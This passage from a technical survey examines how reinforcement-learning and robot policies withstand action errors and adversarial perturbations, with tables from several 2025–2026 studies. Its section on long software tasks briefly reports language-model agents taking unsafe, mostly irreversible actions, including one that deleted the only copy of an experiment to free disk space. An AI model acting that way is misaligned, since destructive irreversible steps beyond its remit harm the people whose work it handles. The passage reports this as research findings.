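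- A joint bends under load like a damped spring and can overshoot when the load changes suddenly.
- If the controller misjudges the arm's weight or its load, the leftover torque depends on the arm's pose.

They combined these effects into seven scenarios and ran π0 on all the LIBERO tasks. They also measured the difference between commanded and executed motion as a share of the command.

| Scenario | Motion error | Success |
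|---|---|---|
| No added faults | 23.4% | 91.1% |
| Gear gaps widening with temperature | 46.1% | 75.5% |
| Friction rising with temperature | 47.5% | 46.1% |
| Worn elbow | 47.0% | 43.9% |
| Heavy load while gripping | 48.6% | 42.3% |
| Worn joints near the base | 56.3% | 34.5% |
| Worn gears in all joints | 38.7% | 26.8% |
| Worn gears and bearings in all joints | 48.2% | 23.0% |

The size of the error poorly predicts how much the success rate falls. Worn gears caused the smallest error of the seven faults but the second-lowest success rate. This may be partly because friction and gear gaps interfere most with slow movements and changes of direction, which an arm needs just before it grasps something.

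The measured error is also an imperfect measure of the fault's severity, because it is expressed as a share of the command, and a policy that is performing poorly gives different commands. The worn-gear scenario has a smaller measured error than the temperature scenario, even though it has at least as much friction and wider gaps.

The timing of a fault also matters. π0 succeeded in 21.1% of episodes when the error in gravity compensation acted throughout the task, and in 42.3% when the same error acted only while the gripper held something, even though the joints also bent more in the second case.

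RoboStress changes the mechanics while keeping the policy and tasks fixed, so it isolates the effect of the dynamics better than tests that add noise. A newer model, π0.5, did better in every scenario, but the relative difficulty of the scenarios was almost the same for both models, which suggests that the mechanics matter more than the choice between these two networks. The benchmark doesn't vary how close the arm has to pass to a hazard, and its success rate doesn't distinguish a harmless missed grasp from a broken object.

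Some of these errors are predictable enough to correct. Lee and colleagues kept training the policy during use, with the measured difference between commanded and actual motion as the only training signal. On two real arms, this raised the average success rate from about 40% to more than 70%. The gains were smaller in simulation, where π0's success rate rose from 41.7% to 44.2%. Subtracting the last average error from the next commands instead lowered success to 23.6%, probably because the error had changed by then.

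### Wrong turns in a building

A wrong action does less harm if the agent can undo it. In *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that follow written directions through photographs of real buildings. The agent moves between fixed viewpoints, and every connection works in both directions, so it can always go back.

One experiment compared ScaleVLN, a model trained to imitate good routes, with NavGRPO, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning. The extra training samples eight routes for each instruction and reinforces those that score above the group's average. To test recovery, the experiment forced each agent to begin with one to three steps that were least likely under its own policy.

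Success means stopping within 3 metres of the target. Path-weighted success multiplies each success by the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken.

| Forced steps | Path-weighted, ScaleVLN | Path-weighted, NavGRPO | Success, ScaleVLN | Success, NavGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.97 | 72.65 | 79.40 | 81.88 |
| 1 | 59.06 | 67.04 | 74.76 | 77.44 |
| 2 | 54.25 | 65.10 | 75.69 | 76.50 |
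| 3 | 47.77 | 62.66 | 74.16 | 75.35 |

After three forced steps at the start, path-weighted success fell by 22.20 points for ScaleVLN and 9.99 for NavGRPO. Plain success fell by 5.24 points for ScaleVLN and 6.53 for NavGRPO, narrowing NavGRPO's lead from 2.48 points to 1.19. NavGRPO's only advantage in handling the forced steps was that it took shorter routes. In successful runs, the average ratio of the shortest route to the route taken dropped from 0.88 to 0.64 for ScaleVLN and from 0.89 to 0.83 for NavGRPO.

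ScaleVLN and NavGRPO use the same kind of network in the same buildings, so the difference between them comes from what they learned. However, each agent was forced to take the steps its own policy rated least likely, so the two may have made different wrong turns. Forcing the same moves on both would be a fairer test. In a second test, each agent drew its move at random from its own policy, instead of taking the most likely one, at 80% of steps on average. Path-weighted success fell by 8.03 points for ScaleVLN and 2.67 for NavGRPO. This test has a similar flaw, because a policy that gives one move nearly all the probability will draw that move almost every time. NavGRPO's score may have fallen less partly because fewer of its moves changed.

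The test contains no hazard. If it had included a staircase that the agent could fall down, the same three steps might have permanently ended some runs.

### Putting perturbations on one scale

Guo and colleagues measure the size of a perturbation as a share of the full action range, while Lee and colleagues (2026) measure it as a share of the command. For a command of size 0.2, the faults in RoboStress add about 0.03 to 0.07 to the error that is always present. An error of 48% of the command can therefore be about as large as an error of 2.5% of the full action range.

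| Test | Change to a command on a range of −1 to 1 | Timing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random noise | Typically 0.1 | Every step | Return falls by 34% |
| π0, noise sweep | 0.05 | Every step | Success falls from 96% to 52% |
| π0, constant offset | 0.03 | Every step, same direction | Success falls from 96% to 23% |
| π0, mechanical faults | About 0.03 to 0.07 extra | Depends on state and motion | Success falls from 91% to between 23% and 76% |
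| NavGRPO | Whole move replaced (no such range) | First three steps | Success falls from 82% to 75% |

The largest perturbation in the table reduces success the least, because the navigating agent can walk back after an error. An arm that has to close its gripper around a bowl has a tolerance of only a few millimetres or centimetres, and the error recurs at every step. A fair comparison would divide the displacement a perturbation causes before the policy can react by the margin the task allows, but none of these studies reports that ratio.

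Large perturbations are also a poor test of sensitivity to small errors. Liu and colleagues tested five algorithms on five simulated robots with perturbations of 25% to 200%, in some tests as a share of the policy's own command. In those tests, a 100% perturbation in the opposite direction cancels the command and a 200% one reverses it, so the return measures how the robot performs with its motors off or running backwards.

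### Long software and computer tasks

Language-model agents that edit code, type commands and operate programs also take long sequences of actions in which an early mistake can spoil later work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs and classified 6,967 mistakes from software and computer-use tasks.

After a correct step, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in computer-use tasks. After a wrong step, the error rates were 40.4% and 58.1%, or 11 to 14 times as high. Agents that had made a mistake still solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the computer-use tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because a failing test exposes a mistake in code even if the agent overlooks it.

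These figures suggest that errors cascade, but they don't prove it, because nobody injected the errors. Suppose agents make mistakes at 2% of steps in 95% of runs and at 60% of steps in the remaining, very hard runs, and that no mistake causes another. A step is then wrong 3.2% of the time after a correct step and 37.5% of the time after a wrong one, which is close to the figures for software. As separate evidence for cascades, two AI models read the runs and labelled mistakes as new or as consequences of earlier ones. The share labelled new fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, though the two models agreed only moderately well. A direct test would insert a wrong step into some copies of a run and compare them with untouched copies.

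In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way and collected more than 3,100 runs. Success held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply. If every step carried the same independent chance of a fatal error, success would drop fastest at the start, so the pattern suggests that longer tasks also make each step harder. Early planning mistakes were especially hard to undo. The agents used models from 2025, so the task lengths at which they failed are out of date.

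An agent's mistakes in typed commands are only partly like the errors of a slightly inaccurate motor. The performance-difference identity and the idea of recoverability apply to any sequence of actions, including typed commands. But a command has no equivalent of a small $\epsilon$, so there is no slope, curvature or Lyapunov exponent to measure. For example, deleting the first character of "./data" gives "/data", a different folder, and the harm depends on what that folder contains. The mistakes are also the agent's own choices rather than errors added to good ones, so the figures mix the quality of the policy with the environment's tolerance for error.

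The findings on hazards are more directly relevant. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible. Some of the unsafe actions occurred in runs that counted as solved. In one such run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment.

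## Training against worst-case action perturbations

Most of the policies in those experiments had trained without an adversary. A designer can instead let an adversary disturb the agent's actions during training, so that the agent learns to maximise its worst-case return.

### Taking over or pushing

Tessler and colleagues define two versions of this problem. In both, the agent follows a policy $\pi$, the adversary follows a policy $\bar\pi$, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength. In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ at each step, so the executed action follows the mixture

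$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\bar\pi(a \mid s).$$

In the noisy version, the machine always executes the blend from the first section, $\tilde a = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a$.

The agent looks for the policy with the highest return against the adversary that is worst for that policy.

A one-step task shows how the two versions differ. A robot beside a ledge chooses a sideways movement $a$ between −1 and 1. If the executed movement is at most 0.8, the reward equals that movement. If it is larger, the robot falls and the reward is −10. Let $\alpha = 0.1$.

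- **Takeover.** Whenever the adversary has control, it plays 1 and the robot falls. The expected reward is $0.9a - 1$, which is highest at $a = 0.8$, where it is −0.28. Moving away from the edge gains the agent nothing, because its choice has no effect during a takeover.
- **Blend.** The machine executes $0.9a$ plus a push of up to 0.1 in either direction. A command of 0.8 can become 0.82, which is a fall. The best fixed command is 0.778. The executed movement then lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and the worst-case reward is 0.6.

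Only the blend makes the agent leave a margin in the action itself. Over many steps, takeovers make it cautious in a different way. The best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_{a} Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a), \qquad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

$V$ is low in states where a takeover would be fatal, so the agent avoids those states if it can. If it can't avoid the ledge, it may still walk right along the edge.

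Tessler and colleagues prove that the takeover version is equivalent to a robust Markov decision process, in which the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities and rewards in a given set. Here the set of transition probabilities is

$$\mathcal P_\alpha = \Big\{(1-\alpha)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar a \sim \bar\pi(s)}\big[P(s' \mid s,\bar a)\big] \;:\; \bar\pi \text{ any policy}\Big\},$$

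and the rewards mix in the same way. Usually a designer has to specify such a set, for example as a range of masses and friction coefficients. Here the single number $\alpha$ defines it. The drawback is that the set contains only changes that some action of the machine could cause. An adversary that controls a cart's wheels can imitate a headwind but not a floor that gives way.

### Why the agent may need to randomise

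In the equation for $V$, the agent's action and the adversary's action appear in separate terms. The agent can therefore choose its best action without guessing what the adversary will do, so a deterministic policy is enough. In the blend, the effect of each action depends on the other, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a predictable agent can be at a disadvantage.

Tessler and colleagues prove this with a one-step task in which the reward is the square of the executed action, so both ends of the range from −1 to 1 are equally good. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent that always plays 1 faces an adversary that plays −1. The machine executes 0.8, and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the expected reward is

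$$\tfrac12(0.9 + 0.1\,\bar a)^2 + \tfrac12(-0.9 + 0.1\,\bar a)^2 = 0.81 + 0.01\,\bar a^2 ,$$

which is at least 0.81 whatever the adversary does.

This advantage holds only if the adversary doesn't know which direction the agent chose, as with a constant motor offset. An adversary that observes each command before perturbing it can always push in the opposite direction, which brings the reward back to 0.64.

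### Results with a learned adversary

For the takeover version, Tessler and colleagues prove that alternating between two steps finds the solution. The agent computes its best policy against the current adversary, and then the adversary switches to the lowest-valued action in each state. Each round shrinks the distance to the solution by at least a factor of $\gamma$. In the blend version, the second step would require solving a small game in every state.

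With neural networks, training cannot fully optimise the agent or the adversary before updating the other. Tessler and colleagues adapted DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate their values. They added a third network for the adversary. For each update of the adversary's network, they updated the agent's network ten times in the takeover version and once in the blend version. The agent's and adversary's networks were both deterministic, so the blend version could not find a randomised policy even where one would be better.

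They chose the settings by testing trained policies on Hopper robots with masses not used in training. The takeover version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. Small changes in the settings could change the blend version's performance radically. With $\alpha = 0.1$, both versions beat ordinary DDPG in most of the other simulated robot tasks, even without disturbance.

Robustness alone can't explain a higher nominal return, because no policy can beat the best policy for the undisturbed task. Ordinary training must have failed to find that policy, and insufficient exploration is one likely reason. On Hopper, the takeover version beat ordinary DDPG even without the usual exploration noise, so the adversary's interventions apparently exposed the agent to enough unfamiliar states. The takeover version lost its advantage when the adversary affected only the updates and not data collection.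 The blend version kept most of its advantage, so its benefit seems to come from the changed training objective.

### A second critic instead of an adversary

OA-PI (optimal adversary-aware policy iteration), the 2025 method of Nie and colleagues, has no adversary network. It estimates the worst-case return directly by repeatedly applying the action-value form of the worst-case equation in the previous section:

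$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(s')}\, Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\Big].$$

Suppose the reward is 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$. In the next state, $Q_{\text{adv}}$ is 50 at the policy's action but 20 at the worst action within $\epsilon$ of it. The new estimate is then $1 + 0.99 \times 20 = 20.8$ instead of 50.5. Repeated updates carry these lower estimates back to earlier states, so $Q_{\text{adv}}$ is also low for a perturbed action that does harm only if a later action is perturbed too.

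Combined with TD3, a successor to DDPG, the method repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts with ordinary exploration noise and stores what happens. No adversary interferes, so the method needs no extra data.
2. The ordinary critic $Q$ learns the nominal action values.
3. The second critic learns $Q_{\text{adv}}$ from the same data. To find the inner minimum, the program changes $\delta$ in 15 to 20 small steps that lower $Q_{\text{adv}}$, keeping every component between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
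4. The program computes two gradients for the policy's weights. One raises $Q$ at the chosen action, and the other raises $Q_{\text{adv}}$ at the worst action nearby.
5. It adds the gradients with weights $\omega$ and $1-\omega$, after removing any conflict between them.

Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, which means that a step along one undoes progress along the other. The program then projects each gradient $g_i$ onto the plane perpendicular to the other gradient $g_j$:

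$$g_i' = g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j .$$

For example, let the nominal gradient be $(1, 0)$ and the worst-case gradient $(-1, 1)$. With $\omega = 0.5$, their plain average is $(0, 0.5)$, which improves only the worst case. The projected gradients are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 1)$, and their average, $(0.25, 0.75)$, improves both. The projection mattered most on Hopper, where the policy scored 2,554 with it and 1,025 without it under an attack that minimises the ordinary action value.

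The PPO version has no projection. It replaces the advantage in PPO's update with $\omega A(s,a) + (1-\omega)\,Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a+\delta^*)$, where $\delta^*$ is the worst perturbation found.

### How far ordinary policies fall

Nie and colleagues attacked the finished policies with perturbations of up to 0.2 on an action range of −1 to 1, or up to 0.15 for Ant, a four-legged robot. For the strongest attack, they trained a new $Q_{\text{adv}}$ for each policy and chose the perturbation that minimised it.

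| Task and algorithm | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | OA-PI, no attack | OA-PI, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, TD3 | 5,548 | 719 | 6,228 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 3,953 | 740 | 4,725 | 1,172 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 3,155 | 621 | 3,618 | 914 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9,745 | 2,941 | 12,088 | 3,228 |
| Ant, PPO | 2,964 | −114 | 3,135 | 523 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,324 | 1,319 | 4,705 | 1,936 |
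| Hopper, PPO | 3,180 | 1,473 | 3,413 | 2,575 |

The ordinary TD3 policies lost between 70% and 87% of their return, and the ordinary PPO policy for Ant lost all of its return. Random noise within the same limit barely revealed this weakness. On Walker2d, it lowered TD3's return only from 3,953 to 3,925.

OA-PI raised the attacked return in every row, though the gain on HalfCheetah was smaller than the measurement uncertainty. TD3 policies trained with OA-PI still lost between 54% and 75% of their return under attack. The benefit was clearer under weaker attacks. When the limit on Walker2d was 0.1, half the limit used in training, the OA-PI policy kept 87% of its return, while the ordinary TD3 policy kept 63%. At 0.2, they kept 25% and 19%. A designer who expects errors of up to 0.1 may therefore do better to train for larger ones.

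Adding random noise to the actions during TD3 training produced part of the improvement on Ant, where the return under attack rose to 2,130, but none of it on HalfCheetah.

Tessler and colleagues' two versions did badly in this comparison. Without any attack, the better one scored 705 on Ant and 1,461 on HalfCheetah, far below ordinary TD3. It came close to TD3 on Hopper, where Tessler and colleagues had chosen their settings, with a score of 2,865. Nie and colleagues used those recommended settings but tuned $\epsilon$ and $\omega$ for each task in their own method, which favours OA-PI. Tessler and colleagues' versions also use DDPG, an older algorithm than TD3, so the gap isn't due only to the difference between the two criteria.

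In a small maze, TD3 rolled a ball close along the walls to reach the goal quickly, while OA-PI took a route farther from the walls.

### Worst cases that depend on the network

OA-PI closely resembles the earlier method of Liang and colleagues, whose update also contains an inner minimum. They take the minimum over $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$, the set of actions that an observation error can make the policy choose. This set is smaller when the network is smoother. In OA-PI, the set always extends $\epsilon$ to either side of the chosen action.

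Liang and colleagues calculate the set by passing ranges of numbers through the network layer by layer. This makes the set too large, because the ranges don't show which values vary together. If $x$ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but treating each $x$ as a separate range gives anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The estimated worst-case return is therefore too low, unless the critic's own errors offset this.

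Their training adds two terms to the usual objective. One raises the worst-case value of the chosen actions, which steers the agent away from places like the route beside the bomb. The other smooths the network and is weighted by the action gap $w(s)$ described earlier. For PPO, which has no ordinary action-value network, they replace $w(s)$ with $V(s) - \min_a \underline Q(s,a)$, the gap between the nominal value and the lowest worst-case action value.

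On the Walker task, their agent earned 20% more under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, which alternates between training an agent and training an adversary. Their agent also needed only about half the training data and time. In the Atari game BankHeist, they compared it with an agent trained only with smoothing. Under an attack that considers one step at a time, their agent scored 1,214 and the smoothing-only agent scored 1,176. Under an attack that plans ahead, the scores fell to 754 and 489, so estimating long-term harm made the agent more robust to that attack than smoothing alone.

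### Flat returns

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy whose return changes little when its weights change, without using an action adversary. They argue that such a policy also withstands changes to its actions.

They call a policy flat up to $E$ if every weight change of size at most $E$ leaves the return exactly the same. A policy is action-robust up to $\Delta$ if every action shift of size at most $\Delta$ does so. Their proposition states that flatness up to $E$ implies robustness up to some $\Delta$ with

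$$\Delta \le \|J\|\,E + O(E^2),$$

where $J$ is the derivative of the policy's average action with respect to its weights. The proof assumes that the policy draws actions from a bell curve of fixed width. A weight change $\varepsilon$ moves the centre of the curve by about $J\varepsilon$, which is the same as adding $J\varepsilon$ to every action drawn. If the weight change doesn't alter the return, neither does the action shift.

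This reasoning covers only shifts that a single weight change produces in all states at once. Suppose a robot steers with the command $\theta x$, where $x$ is its distance from the centre line of a narrow bridge. If it walks exactly along the centre, the command is zero for every $\theta$, so the return is flat in $\theta$, but a small motor error could still push the robot off the bridge. A real network usually has a weight that adds a constant to every command, so its flatness covers some constant offsets, but it may not cover an adversary that pushes left in one state and right in the next.

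The inequality also provides only an upper bound on $\Delta$, but a designer needs a lower bound for a guarantee.

Flatness can help near a hazard, up to a point. If an action error of 0.02 makes the agent fall, a weight change that shifts the action by 0.02 does the same, so the return can't stay flat under larger weight changes. For a given $J$, a larger flat region therefore requires a larger margin from the hazard. But a network can also become flatter without gaining any margin, because its actions respond less to its weights. With a margin of 0.02, the return stays flat up to a weight change of 0.01 if each unit of change moves the action by 2, and up to 0.2, twenty times as far, if each unit moves it by 0.1.

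The training procedure, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), changes the weights by a small amount $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. If the return is flat just before a sudden drop, the gradient that sets the direction of the change does not indicate where the drop is. SAM also evaluates the changed weights on data that the original policy collected, without running the changed policy to see where it would go. Exploration noise can reveal the drop if it sometimes carries the agent over the edge during training.

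That may have happened in a navigation task with a narrow gap between two obstacles. PPO took the shortest path through the gap, while PPO with SAM went around. Lee and Yoon also tested simulated robots with Gaussian action noise of standard deviation 0.2. They measured the largest curvature of the return surface, where a lower value means a flatter surface.

| Task | PPO, no noise | PPO, noise | SAM, no noise | SAM, noise | Curvature, PPO | Curvature, SAM |
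|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,758 | 1,469 | 6,523 | 4,949 | 15,193 | 276 |
| Hopper | 3,217 | 1,467 | 3,766 | 2,312 | 131 | 81 |
| Walker2d | 4,883 | 607 | 5,129 | 2,033 | 7,240 | 272 |

SAM reduced both the curvature and the loss from noise in all three tasks, with the smallest reductions in both on Hopper. This fits the claim, but the noise was random, and Nie and colleagues' results show that random noise can reveal very little about the worst case.

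The baselines also differ greatly between studies. On Walker2d, Lee and Yoon's ordinary PPO policy lost 88% of its return. Nie and colleagues' policy lost 8% under random shifts of exactly 0.2 up or down, which have the same standard deviation as Lee and Yoon's perturbations. Part of SAM's advantage may therefore come from an unusually fragile baseline.

### Caution, instability and hand-set limits

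An agent trained for the worst case may give up reward to guard against errors that rarely happen. In a pole-balancing task, Tessler and colleagues' takeover version did worse than ordinary DDPG. They suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to succeed at all. If so, the agent could not learn which actions were better, because it failed whatever it did.

Nie and colleagues report that nominal returns rose in all seven of their comparisons. Such gains are possible only where ordinary training falls short of the best policy. On the cliff-walking grid, Q-learning already finds the shortest route, so taking the safer one, which is always two steps longer, lowers the nominal return. OA-PI makes this trade-off adjustable through $\omega$. Its policies did better under weak disturbances with $\omega$ around 0.6, and under strong ones with $\omega$ around 0.4.

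Training two opponents together can also be unstable, because each one's task changes whenever the other learns. When Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more updates than the agent, performance dropped, although their theory for the takeover version predicts no difference. Replacing the adversary with a second critic avoids training two opponents but adds computation. For the same number of training steps on Walker2d, OA-PI took 5.4 hours and ordinary TD3 took 1.9, but OA-PI matched TD3's nominal return after 2.7 hours. With SAM on Hopper, a $\rho$ of 0.01 worked best, and training became unstable at 0.05.

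A policy may also learn to resist only the adversary it trained with. On Walker, the agent trained against a learned adversary hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues read as a possible sign of overfitting to that adversary. Their own agent lowered its body, a posture that should help against many kinds of disturbance. Minimizing over all permitted actions during training is meant to cover every adversary within the limit, but the program only approximates that minimum. Nie and colleagues' strongest attack relies on the same kind of critic as their training, so a different adversary might expose weaknesses that both miss.

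All of these methods require someone to choose a limit, and a small error in that choice can have serious consequences near a hazard. In the one-step ledge task, the best command for $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.778. If the true value of $\alpha$ is 0.15, the robot may execute $0.85 \times 0.778 + 0.15 = 0.81$ and fall.

Designers can base the limit on measured motor errors, but a single number describes those errors poorly. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their limit stays fixed throughout an episode, while real disturbances vary. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting $\alpha$ depend on the state, which would suit an arm whose joints are less accurate under load. The designer would then have to know how the errors vary with the state.

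## Training policies to keep a distance from hazards

Adversarial training protects the agent indirectly, by training it to maximize its return when its actions are perturbed. A more direct approach is to train the policy to keep a margin from the hazard, so that the agent can keep avoiding it even after a perturbed action.

Maximizing the worst-case return can conflict with keeping a distance from hazards. Suppose a detour around a ditch lowers the return by 6 and falling into the ditch lowers it by 5. A policy that keeps a margin takes the detour, but the direct route has the higher worst-case return because even a certain fall lowers the return by less. A robot that never moves may have a perfect margin but receive no reward.

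Worst-case training also keeps the policy only as far from a hazard as the chosen limit on perturbations requires. In the one-step ledge task, the worst push would take a robot following the best command exactly to the edge.

### Counting viable actions

In their 2025 paper, Massiani and colleagues argue that a margin can arise without any adversary, from a bonus for random behaviour that many training algorithms already include. The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy,

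$$\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s),$$

which is 0 if the policy always takes the same action in state $s$ and $\ln n$ if it chooses evenly among $n$ actions. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

Now require the policy to be safe, so that it never takes an action that makes failure unavoidable. It can then spread its choices only over the viable actions, which limits its entropy:

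$$\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot \mid s)) \le \ln(\text{number of viable actions in } s).$$

States beside a hazard usually have fewer viable actions, so the agent can earn less of the bonus there. The smaller bonus lowers the value of actions that lead to those states, and of the actions before them, so the hazard influences the policy from several steps away.

Suppose an agent can move to one of three states, which have four, two and one viable actions. Rewards are equal everywhere, and all the viable actions in these states are equally good afterwards. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's value including future bonuses. A next state with $n$ viable actions adds $\gamma\alpha\ln n$ to $q$, so the probability is proportional to $n^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$:

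| Viable actions in the next state | Highest possible entropy there | Probability of moving there |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 56% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 29% |
| 1 | 0 | 15% |

The state with four viable actions offers a discounted bonus of up to $0.95 \times 1.39\,\alpha = 1.32\,\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the temperature. If moving to the state with one viable action earns an extra reward of 1, the agent is more likely to choose the state with four only if $\alpha$ is above 0.76.

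Rewarding the policy's entropy would work better than rewarding the agent for being in states with many viable actions. A state may have four viable actions, three of which lead into a narrow passage. The policy's entropy accounts for this because the policy has to use the actions, including those three, to earn the bonus.

After training, designers often remove the randomness and have the policy take only the most likely action in each state. The margin is meant to protect this deterministic policy. The stochastic policy used in training still sometimes visits risky states.

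### Penalties, proofs and a gap between them

A learning agent doesn't know in advance which actions are viable. Massiani and colleagues therefore replace the safety requirement with a penalty for entering the failure set. For systems with finitely many states and actions and deterministic dynamics, they prove three things:

- Raising the temperature never lowers the total discounted entropy of the best safe policy. At very high temperatures, this policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone.
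- A large enough penalty makes the probability of every critical action as small as the designer likes, and brings the policy as close as desired to the best safe one.
- Above some finite penalty, the most likely action in every viable state is itself viable.

No finite penalty makes the random policy completely safe, because the formula $e^{q/\alpha}$ gives every action some probability. If a critical action's value is 10 below the best action's, the agent takes it about once for every 22,000 times it takes the best action when the temperature $\alpha$ is 1, but about once for every 7 times when $\alpha$ is 5. The penalty therefore has to grow with the temperature to keep critical actions equally rare.

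None of these results proves that the final policy withstands action noise. Massiani and colleagues measure robustness by total entropy and support its connection to noise with an informal argument and experiments. Their theory does not guarantee that the policy will tolerate action errors of any particular size.

### The fenced cliff

Their first experiment uses a small grid with three cliff cells in the middle of the bottom row and a column of target cells on the right. Each move outside the target gives a reward of −1. A fence removes the moves into the cliff, so a cell beside the cliff has three actions instead of four, and the highest possible entropy there is 1.10 instead of 1.39.

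Massiani and colleagues computed the best policies with a discount factor of 0.95. As the temperature rose, the most likely path moved away from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. With entropy as the only objective, the most likely path from the left side led to the top left corner and never reached the target.

The fence makes a fall impossible, so the path stays away from it only because fewer actions are available beside it. The path doesn't avoid the outer walls, because bumping into a wall still counts as an available action. The method therefore measures how many actions are available rather than physical distance.

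In a second version without the fence, the agent can enter the cliff and receives a penalty once. It then stays there permanently and keeps collecting the entropy bonus, which is worth up to $\alpha \ln 4/(1-0.95) = 27.7\,\alpha$ in total. At $\alpha = 4$ that is 111, so a penalty that works at a low temperature can fail at a high one. Ending the episode at failure reduces this problem because the agent loses all later bonuses.

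### Noise on a pendulum and a hopping robot

The next experiments use the one-legged Hopper and the pendulum described earlier, which is rewarded for leaning towards an angle that its motor can't hold. Keeping the pendulum further from that angle (a margin in the state) leaves more torque to correct an error (a margin in the action). Holding it at 20 degrees takes 86% of the motor's maximum torque, while holding it at 5 degrees takes 22%.

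Massiani and colleagues used SAC to train 25 policies at each temperature, without action noise. They then ran each policy for 100 episodes, taking its most likely action at every step and adding uniform random noise to it. The table gives the share of episodes without a failure. The noise limit is a percentage of the largest command.

| Temperature | Pendulum, 50% noise | Pendulum, 100% noise | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, 50% noise | Hopper, 100% noise |
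|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

Without noise, the pendulum never failed at any temperature, so an ordinary test would not have shown that temperature affected failures. At 50% noise, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 prevented every failure. Increases beyond 0.8 helped little or made performance worse.

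The Hopper results are harder to interpret. Higher temperatures produced a slower gait, and some policies learned to stand still, which the table counts as a success because the robot doesn't fall. Success rates also varied widely among policies trained at the same temperature. At a temperature of 0.8 and 80% noise, they averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. The noise was also random rather than adversarial.

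The return without noise fell in both tasks as the temperature rose. Designers often lower the temperature towards the end of training so that the policy concentrates on the reward. Massiani and colleagues advise against this where robustness matters, because it removes the incentive to keep a distance from hazards.

### A guarantee for the return

An earlier theorem also connects entropy with robustness, but it protects something else. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that training with an entropy bonus maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of changes to the dynamics and rewards. For this, the designer has to replace the reward $r$, which must be positive, with a more pessimistic one,

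$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\ln r + \mathcal H[s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and the second term is the entropy of the next state. The set of changes grows with the policy's entropy.

A one-step task with four equally rewarded actions shows why randomness can protect the return. An adversary who knows the policy can lower the reward of each action $a$ by $x_a$, or raise it if $x_a$ is negative, as long as the average of $e^{x_a}$ over the four actions is at most 1. If the agent always plays the same action, the adversary can lower its reward by almost $\ln 4 = 1.39$ by greatly raising the rewards of the other three. If the agent picks between two actions with equal probability, its expected reward falls by at most 0.69. If it plays all four equally often, the adversary cannot lower its expected reward at all. In general, the largest loss is $\ln 4$ minus the policy's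 entropy.

However, if one of the four actions leads off a ledge, the policy with the best-protected return takes that action a quarter of the time. Similarly, in Eysenbach and Levine's illustration, a robot learns to push a puck to a goal, and an obstacle then appears on the usual path. The policy trained without the bonus almost always hits the obstacle. The random policy often gets around it, which improves the average return, but some of its pushes still hit the obstacle.

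A bound on the return only loosely limits the number of failures. If a successful run earns 1,000 and a fall earns nothing, a guaranteed average of 900 still permits falls in 10% of runs. Massiani and colleagues count any failure as a violation, but they have no comparable theorem for changed dynamics.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that, for any collection of possible reward functions, there is a single reward for which entropy-regularised training finds the policy with the best worst-case return. The proof constructs this reward from that policy, so a designer would have to find the policy first.

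Randomness alone does not protect a policy. *Action-Space Entropy Regularization in Bayesian Markowitz* (2026) points out that an entropy bonus in its investment model adds symmetric random variation to the investor's position, which can increase losses as easily as reduce them. That model has no forbidden region to restrict the investor's choices. In the cliff grid, the margin comes from combining the bonus with the missing actions.

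### Handing control to a recovery policy

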